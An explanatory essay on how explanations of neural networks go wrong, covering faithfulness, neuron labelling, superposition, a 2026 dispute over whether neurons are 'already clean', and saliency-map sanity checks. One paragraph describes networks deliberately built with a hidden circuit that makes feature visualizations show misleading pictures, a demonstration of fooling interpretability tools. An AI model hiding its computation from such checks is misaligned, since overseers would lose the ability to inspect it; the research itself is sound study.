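# How explanations of neural networks' internal computation go wrong, and how the errors are detected

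## What it means for an explanation of a neural network to be right or wrong

An explanation of a neural network is a simplified account, made for people, of what the network computes or why it gave a particular output. Researchers call producing these accounts interpretability. People want such explanations because they use neural networks in medicine, commerce and law, but nobody wrote down the rules by which the networks operate. An explanation is wrong when the details it includes do not match what the network does. Leaving details out is not in itself an error, since every explanation does so. Readers usually have no direct way to notice when an explanation is wrong.

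### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long arithmetic calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The 3Blue1Brown math lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* works through a small one that recognizes handwritten digits. The input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). These go into a first layer of 784 neurons. A neuron is just a place that holds a number, called its activation. Two layers of 16 neurons each follow, then an output layer of ten, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit whose neuron has the largest activation.

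Each neuron after the first layer gets its activation from all the neurons in the layer before. The computer multiplies every earlier activation *a* by a weight *w*, adds up the products, adds one more number *b* (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve σ that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

activation = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

A person could choose the weights of one such neuron by hand. If the weights are positive on a short row of pixels and negative on the pixels just above and below, the neuron's activation will be high when the image has a horizontal stroke there. But even this toy network has 13,002 parameters (784×16 + 16×16 + 16×10 weights and 42 biases), and current language models have many billions.

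Training sets the network's 13,002 weights and biases. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* describes the procedure. The computer starts with random values, runs the network on tens of thousands of labelled images, and computes a loss. For each image, it adds up the squared differences between the ten outputs and the correct ones (1 for the right digit, 0 for the others), and it averages these sums over all the images. Calculus then gives the direction and relative size of the small changes to the weights and biases that would lower the loss fastest. The computer makes all those changes at once and repeats the process many times. Because the loss depends only on the outputs, it does not reward intermediate steps that a person could follow. A different random start can also lead to a different set of weights.

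The same lessons suggest an explanation of the middle layers that is plausible but false for this network. In this explanation, the second layer detects short edges, the third combines edges into loops and lines, and the last combines loops and lines into digits. The trained network classifies about 96% of new images correctly, but 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* describes the weights into the second layer as "almost random", and they show loose blobs rather than edge detectors. The network also confidently classifies an image of pure noise as a 5, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it recognizes digits by their loops and lines.

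Complete access to a network is not enough to understand it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) stresses how odd this is, because researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat any run perfectly, and can overwrite any activation, like a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. The weights determine everything the network does, but somebody has to translate them into terms that a person can use to predict its behaviour.

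### The kinds of explanation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one common way of explaining a network. Researchers split the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, then test those hypotheses. Much of the variety among explanations comes from the choice of parts.

An attribution map gives each pixel or word in the input a score meant to show how much it contributed to one output. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the image or text. A neuron label is a word or phrase, such as "dog faces", for whatever makes a particular neuron inside the network activate strongly. Researchers commonly choose the label by looking at the inputs that activate the neuron most.

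A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property of the input from the network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry that information in some form. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for properties without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions (fixed patterns across many neurons) from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction matches one feature, meaning one property of the input that the network represents, and they label the directions much as others label neurons.

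A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour. Researchers gather evidence for a circuit by removing or neutralising components (ablation), or by copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another (activation patching), and observing how the output changes. Finally, language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences, of their own answers or of another network's activations. These are the easiest explanations to read, but their fluency is not evidence that they match the network's computation.

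### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's plausibility is easy to confuse with its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. It gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

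*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) illustrates the difference between a faithful explanation and one that merely sounds sensible. It describes a deliberately bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. If it calls a husky in snow a wolf, an explanation that marks the snow is faithful. Someone looking for sensible reasons might still dismiss that explanation as a glitch, because snow is an absurd reason for calling an animal a wolf. An explanation that marks the muzzle and ears would be false, even though it would sound sensible to identify a wolf by those features.

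People can come to accept a strange but faithful explanation. The experimenters showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that pointed to the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The group was small and knew about this kind of shortcut, so we can infer little from these results about how a judge or a doctor would react.

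Ribeiro and colleagues could call the snow explanation correct because they had deliberately trained the classifier to rely on snow. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgment as a substitute for such knowledge, because people who understood a model well enough to grade explanations of it would not need the explanations. Human ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject grading explanations against the answers a person would give, since a good explanation of a mistaken output has to describe the mistake.

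They also reject a subtler test, whether explanations help people do their work. Their counterexample is an invented system that puts a heat map over a text. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the map highlights content words, and their decisions improve, even though the maps have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. This is a serious objection to user studies that rely on this test, even those that find real benefits, because a false explanation can still help people make better decisions.

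The most convenient way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to compare its outputs with the network's. If the explanation is itself a small program, one can run both on the same inputs and count how often they agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and ask for more. Their explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate values that the explanation gives for each layer to closely match the network's activations there, over a stated range of inputs. Matching outputs isn't enough because different procedures can produce the same answers. For example, if one person sums the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them in turn and another computes 100 × 101 ÷ 2, one can't tell from their totals who used which method.

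Neither standard is likely to give a clear yes or no. An explanation is simpler than the network, so it loses information and will fail to match the network on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it is unproductive to keep refuting one method after another by counterexample. They propose instead to grade how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a neighbourhood of inputs. That seems right, but they do not supply a measure for doing so.

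### Four kinds of error

If faithfulness comes in degrees, it helps to know in what ways an explanation can fall short. Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, distinguish four. They treat an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, which ought to give the same answers as the network to some chosen set of questions. A question may concern an ordinary run (what is the output for this image?) or an intervention (what would the output be if this activation were zero?). The error of an explanation *e* is then an average over the questions *q*:

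L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, answer to q according to e)

D measures how far apart two answers are. Before computing L, a researcher has to choose which questions to count and how often to count each one, which explanations to allow (all circuits, say, or all heat maps), and which D to use.

**Estimation error** arises because researchers never see all inputs or ask all questions. They estimate L from a sample, and an unrepresentative sample may lead them to pick the wrong explanation. For example, someone who reads the twenty sentences that activate a neuron most might label it "food", but might have chosen "restaurants" with a different collection of text. Repeating the analysis on fresh samples exposes the problem, and more data reduces it.

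Sometimes every explanation of the allowed form fits the network poorly, so even the lowest achievable L is high. Statisticians call this misspecification. For example, many attribution maps assume that each input contributes separately and that the contributions add up. A network might take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the best additive explanation by least squares predicts one half every time. It gives both inputs a score of zero, even though changing either one always changes the output.

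**Several incompatible explanations can fit equally well.** This happens when L has more than one lowest point. Statisticians call the problem a lack of identifiability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to become masculine or feminine. Suppose that the activation of one neuron determines whether the output is masculine, and that in the training text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The labels "doctor" and "male" then fit that neuron equally well. The difference matters because under the first label the model infers gender from profession, while under the second it expresses a gender already given. Telling the labels apart requires text in which they differ, such as a sentence about a woman who is a doctor.

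An explanation can rest on a sound measurement that does not bear on its claim. For example, a probe may be able to detect from an image classifier's activations whether a photograph was taken at night. The pixels already contain that information, and it can survive into later layers even if nothing there depends on it. The probe's accuracy is a sound measure of what information the activations carry, but it is an error to report it as evidence that the classifier uses the time of day.

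Méloux and colleagues regard the lack of a unique answer as the deepest of these problems and the common root of most published failures. They prove that it can happen, using a tiny network with two redundant pathways. Their claim that it happens for most questions researchers ask about large networks is less secure, because it rests on their interpretation of a long list of reported problems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They think a trained network contains one idealised account of its own computation, and that the task is to extract it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because there may well be one right answer even if the available measurements fail to single it out.

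### The dead salmon and the limits of the comparison

The title of Méloux and colleagues' paper refers to *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a 2009 neuroscience poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues. The experimenters put a dead salmon into a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then applied a standard analysis, which divides the scanned volume into small cubes called voxels and tests whether the signal in each one differs between photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

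When nothing is there, a test with that threshold gives a false alarm about once in a thousand tries, so 8,064 tests will produce about eight on average. Corrections for multiple comparisons tighten the threshold to allow for the number of tests. Bennett and colleagues applied two of them, one that limits the chance of any false alarm and one that limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. With either correction, no active voxels remained, even at lenient settings. In the longer paper of the same title, they looked at 260 brain-imaging studies from 2008 in one leading journal and found that 67 had reported results without any such correction.

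Some errors in interpretability are of this type. Méloux and colleagues took the language model BERT, replaced all its weights with random numbers, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They then checked many patterns of activation, layer by layer, for a correlation with whether the review was favourable. Several passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, even though the network had learned nothing. The researchers expect a correction for multiple comparisons to remove these correlations, as it did for the fish.

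In the same random network, however, a simple probe also predicted better than chance whether a review was positive or negative. Unlike the signal in the salmon, this one was not noise. A random network is a fixed function of its input, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" still produce different numbers, and a probe can detect the difference. Because the finding is true of the activations, a correction for chance need not remove it. But it would be false to claim that the network learned to compute sentiment, and testing such a claim requires a comparison with random networks rather than with guessing.

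A stricter threshold also doesn't help when an explanation has the wrong form, or when two explanations fit equally well. If all the doctors in a text are men and all the men are doctors, the labels "doctor" and "male" would both pass any significance test, and a larger sample of such text would only make both look better.

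## Why learned features need not match human concepts, and how neurons get misnamed

Better text can show whether "doctor" or "male" fits the neuron, but for some neurons no ordinary word fits. Training strengthens whatever patterns lower the loss, whether or not people have noticed or named them. A researcher who labels such a neuron with the nearest familiar word may get an explanation that reads well but is partly false.

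### Optimisation and human reasoning

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguishes three reasons why people cannot understand an algorithm's decisions. Its owner may keep it secret, which disclosure would fix, or people may not know how to read code, which education would fix. Burrell thinks a third obstacle would remain even then, because machine learning adjusts a great many quantities at once to optimise a score, while people reason about a few meaningful things at a time. The resulting rules therefore need not have a form that people can follow.

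One of Burrell's examples is a simple spam filter that gives each word in its vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. She applies it to the familiar scam letter in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune. A person recognises the story, but the filter's input only records which words occur, and the words that count most towards "spam" include dull ones such as "our" and "click". Anyone can print out all the weights, but they don't provide the sort of reason a person would give, because the decision depends on the total rather than on any single word.

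This argument shows that learned patterns may fail to match human concepts, but not that they usually fail. Human concepts are often useful for prediction, so a network might well learn something close to them. We need experiments to find out how often that happens.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases in which networks learned shortcuts, which are decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. In one example, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put stars where the moons had been, it called them moons, because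 it had learned the positions and not the shapes. Both rules fitted the training pictures perfectly, and nothing in the loss favoured the one a person would have chosen.

The same thing happens by accident. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from some hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It could identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed in the corner of the scan, and some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others. A researcher who assumed the classifier based its answers on the lungs would have misdescribed it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend against attributing a sophisticated ability to a network when a shortcut would explain its answers equally well.

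A metal token is at least visible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that networks also use patterns that people cannot see. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature be any function f that turns an image x into a number. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

average of y · f(x) > 0

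A feature is robustly useful if it still predicts the class after someone has altered every image in the most damaging way possible, within a limit too small for people to notice. Ilyas and colleagues focused on features that are useful but not robust. Such a feature does predict the class, but an invisible change to the pixels can reverse its relationship to the class.

One experiment tested whether networks rely on features that people can't see. The experimenters took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, altered each training photograph very slightly until an existing classifier put it in the next class on the list, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, every label in the new collection is wrong. The dogs, for example, still look like dogs but are all labelled "frog". The experimenters then trained a new classifier on this collection alone and tested it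 on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 43.7% right, where guessing would get 10%. A classifier that had learned what a dog looks like to people would have called the dogs frogs and scored close to zero. The new classifier must therefore have learned from the invisible changes, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

This is strong evidence that some predictive patterns have no counterpart in human perception. But Ilyas and colleagues also found that networks trained to withstand small alterations rely on these patterns much less, so the mismatch depends partly on how people train the networks.

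### What a reader can follow

People overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, which can make the mismatch between learned features and human concepts harder to notice. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked graduate students to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again, this time lower. In further experiments, ratings fell much less when the subject was capital cities, film plots or how to bake biscuits. Rozenblit and Keil call this overconfidence about mechanisms the illusion of explanatory depth. It was strongest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones, apparently because people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work. The experiments did not involve neural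 networks, but a tidy diagram of labelled neurons could plausibly have the same effect.

People can also consider only a limited number of interacting things together. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues gave 30 people experienced in interpreting data a series of graphs in which each variable's effect depended on the others. Performance dropped sharply between three variables and four, and was no better than chance with five. People cope with larger systems by grouping parts and treating each group as one thing, which works only if the groups can be understood more or less separately.

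### Naming a neuron from its strongest inputs

The usual way to name a neuron is simple:

1. Collect a large set of texts or images.
2. Run them all through the network and record the neuron's activation each time.
3. Sort the inputs by activation and keep the top ten or twenty.
4. Look for something these have in common, and use it as the label.

Each step can go wrong. Keeping only the top twenty leaves out almost all the cases that matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in the language model it studied had most of their influence when their activation was in its highest or lowest 3%. In a text of a million words, the highest 3% alone is about 30,000 places, so someone who reads twenty has seen less than a thousandth of those places.

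A neuron's apparent meaning also depends on which texts are used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran sentences from several collections through BERT, including Wikipedia, novels and questions from the website Quora. Within one collection, the sentences that activated a given neuron most strongly often shared an obvious theme, but in another collection they often shared a different, equally obvious one. Someone using only one collection would have found a neat label for the neuron and seen no sign that anything was wrong.

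Neurons get misnamed partly for a geometric reason. If each sentence is a point in the space of activations, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and sentences from different collections occupy different regions. The sentences that activate a neuron most are the points furthest in one direction. These tend to be neighbours, so they tend to share a topic whatever the neuron does. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect with weighted combinations of neurons. A shared topic among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that topic. Repeating the procedure on a second, quite different collection is easy and exposes many bad labels, but not those that fail only on texts found in neither collection.

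For networks that process images, researchers can avoid choosing a collection of images by synthesising the input. They start from noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels until the neuron responds very strongly. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that the resulting pictures can be badly misleading. They built networks with an extra circuit that distinguishes synthetic images from natural ones. These networks behaved normally on photographs, but the synthesised pictures showed whatever the experimenters wanted. This proves only that deception is possible, since no one expects ordinary training to produce such a circuit. However, they also compared activations layer by layer in an ordinary image classifier and found that it processes synthesised pictures very differently from photographs. A picture synthesised to activate a neuron may therefore have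 little to do with the neuron's role when the network processes real images.

Even a perfect account of a neuron's inputs leaves out the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. The model multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the neuron's activation and adds the result to its running calculation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 that pushes the output towards the word "John", both in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel and in one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs might think the neuron responds to unrelated things and miss that it promotes the same word in both prompts.

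Some researchers have responded by allowing a neuron several labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that divides a neuron's strong activations into separate meanings, then checks each description against the neuron's activations and revises it. In three open models, its descriptions predicted activations better than labels written in one pass. But more labels will usually fit better, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the network treats those meanings as separate.

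### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. It also describes an attempt to use GPT-4 to label the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an earlier language model. Short explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of the neurons, or about 1.7%.

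For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with two neurons and three features. Give the features these directions, 120 degrees apart:

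A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the two neurons have activations 1 and 0. The network can check for a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction and adding the products. The result is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If the network treats negative results as zero, it correctly detects only A, even though two neurons store three features. If A and B are both present, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network still detects the right features, but at half strength. Such interference does little harm if features rarely occur together. But the second neuron responds to both B and C, which may be unrelated.

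Neurons can also be polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. Suppose a network has two features, A and B, and two neurons, one computing A + B and the other A − B. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features' directions are at right angles to each other. So a polysemantic neuron is not by itself evidence of superposition, though people debating these neurons have often conflated the two.

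If superposition is widespread, labelling neurons one at a time won't work, because the mix of features that share a neuron is close to arbitrary. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders to look for the directions in activation space that represent features.

### Are networks "already clean"?

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes this neuron and a circuit in which the network appeared to spread a car feature across several neurons for dogs.

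On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the people who had found that circuit, announced that they had misread it. His informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that neurons were readable all along. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats' faces and car fronts share. Superposition requires some later part of the network to recover the car information supposedly hidden in the dog neurons, and he finds that no part does. He says he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

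Cammarata's best evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer made sense to the researchers. He trained a version with architectural improvements that others had since devised to help deep networks learn, keeping the size and training data the same. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer confusing, the new one should have been confusing too. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, neurons in the smaller networks should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, he reports, they covered broader categories, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network had neurons for many kinds of car.

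Cammarata's figures for language models are rougher. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent jumble of functions to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

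Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on judgments about how weak an activation can be and still count, and about what to treat as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but turned out to predict that the next word would be "boat". His software had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. He says he removed the overall score from the essay, then restored it because early readers felt lost without a number.

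These choices matter more than the essay suggests. With enough patience, one can link almost any two things by a chain of reasonable steps, and "do it yourself" shows how far such a chain can go. Cammarata can defend that case because one can watch the neuron change during training. For a neuron without such a history, a judge who looks for relations will probably find some. A useful control would be to give judges sets that mix texts from different neurons and count how often they still find "one main job". The V shape also needs testing, because someone chose this new label the same way as the old one, by looking at examples. If it is correct, the neuron should respond to V shapes on objects that are neither cats nor cars.

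Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, is a startup that develops technology for explaining how AI models behave, so it has a financial interest in models turning out to be explicable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Altman spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026 and that OpenAI considered buying it. The same outlet's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that Cammarata's work particularly interested Altman during the talks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations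 that would assess its models and safeguards. All of this is a good reason to want other people to check the findings, though it doesn't make them false.

Several prominent researchers were unconvinced by the essay, according to MIT Technology Review's reporting, which Newsroom America summarises in *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Potts had previously written of the field's rapid innovation and growing list of successes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), for a meeting that Goodfire helped to organise. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.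 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall picture much. Nanda also objects that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

The 90% and 0.01% figures can both be right because they measure different things. Someone can name nearly every part of an engine and still have very little idea how it runs. Hilton's figure is hard to check because there is no agreed unit of understanding, but his point doesn't depend on it. Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

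### What the follow-up experiments found

Some evidence that neurons are better units than their reputation suggests was available before the essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as the learned features of sparse autoencoders do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, where the main directions of variation across many neurons gave more complete and easily understood explanations than single neurons did. The two results are compatible if newer architectures produce more readable neurons, as Cammarata believes.

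Goodfire published its technical companion in November, with Cammarata among the authors. Tigges and colleagues examined a larger mixture-of-experts Qwen model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero at every step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given that description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

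That last test is easier than it sounds. One of their neurons responds to Colorado, but a vaguer description such as "American states" would also separate most passages about Colorado from random text. Using passages about Utah instead of random text would make the test harder. Their stronger evidence comes from a different experiment, in which they removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the damage they judged recoverable. They also concede that some neurons are polysemantic, which is a more modest position than the one in the title of Cammarata's essay.

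Shone and Dunlap support the optimistic side. They studied what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They are not fully independent, because they did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire.

The most informative challenge so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which ran the weak-activation test on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. That number rose with model size in all four families compared. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which looks like growing cleanliness, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

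They also found that some of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. If the router sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons will look selective whatever they compute. When the group sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, the neurons in two such models looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, or tested the 90% figure itself.

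Their count of neurons seems directly relevant to the main point in dispute. Even if every one of the 286,000 neurons had a short, accurate label, a person could not follow the whole calculation without grouping the neurons, and the groups would need explanations of their own. Halford and colleagues' volunteers could not handle five interacting variables. Labels would still help with narrow questions, such as which neurons pushed the model towards "John".

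In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also objects to the choice of texts, because people most need explanations when a model meets something unusual. testingthewaters asks for the same tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. This is reasonable given the BERT results, because a label that holds on ordinary text may fail on these inputs.

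### New words for machine concepts

Even if Cammarata is right about the V shape, English has no word for the category "cat faces and car fronts". In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words for such cases, as people already do for one another when a new idea becomes useful enough. They argue that a good new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise.

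Researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving all the existing weights unchanged. They used examples of better and worse responses to train it, so that putting the word in a prompt would produce the behaviour they wanted. One such word gave them better control over the length of answers, and another made repeated answers to the same prompt more varied.

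These experiments show that people can teach a model a word for a concept they already understand, such as length or variety. It is harder to give people a word for something that only the model represents. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked models to explain their new words in plain English, then put those explanations into prompts in place of the words. Some explanations produced the right behaviour even though they contained terms that had no apparent connection with it to a human reader. The researchers call these terms machine-only synonyms. A person who learned the new word from such an explanation could use it successfully and still be wrong about what it means to the model.

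## Maps of important inputs

An attribution map scores the parts of an input by importance. Nobody has to name what the network has learned, because readers can see what the high-scoring parts contain. But the methods for computing these maps use different definitions of "important". Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where the maps are often called saliency maps.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

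The simplest map comes straight from calculus. Let F(x) be the network's score for one class, where the input x is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The gradient attribution of input i is

∂F/∂xᵢ

The gradient attribution for xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. For a linear model such as F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient attributions are the weights w₁ and w₂. A neural network isn't linear, so its gradient describes the network's behaviour only very close to one input.

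That causes trouble when the score levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a tiny network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x has no effect there. But the output would be 0 if x were 0, so it seems odd to give x no credit.

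Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The computer moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has moved:

attribution of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1.

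So the gradient gives x a score of 0 and integrated gradients gives it a score of 1, though both methods are reasonable and neither score is a mistake. The gradient measures whether a small change from x's current value would alter the output, while integrated gradients accounts for the difference between the current output and the output at the baseline. Someone looking at a finished heat map can't tell which of these it shows.

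Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that its scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). This is useful when the output is a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and someone wants to know how much each input contributed to it. But the same total can be divided in more than one way. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole total of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley value, on which the popular method SHAP relies, gives each input ½. It is calculated by switching the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each one's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

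The scores can also depend on choices that don't affect the network's behaviour. Suppose an engineer adds 1 to every input value and adjusts the biases in the first layer to cancel the change, so every image still gets the same answer. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that such a constant shift makes many methods produce misleading maps. For example, if a method multiplies the gradient by the input and the gradient is 3, shifting an input from 2 to 3 raises its attribution from 6 to 9.

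### The weight-randomisation test

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It has no access to any classifier, but its output closely resembles some attribution maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a test that does not rely on how good a map looks. If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

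"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of these maps. In the first, the researchers computed a map for a photograph, replaced the weights of the network's top layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomised the next layer down, and so on, until no learned weights remained. For the largest network, an image classifier called Inception v3, this took 17 stages. At each stage they measured how closely the new map resembled the original. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

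Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed a great deal and passed. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map from activations and gradients in a late layer where each activation still corresponds to a region of the image. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. It computes a gradient backwards through the layers but sets negative values to zero on the way, which makes the maps crisp and attractive. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM maps by guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

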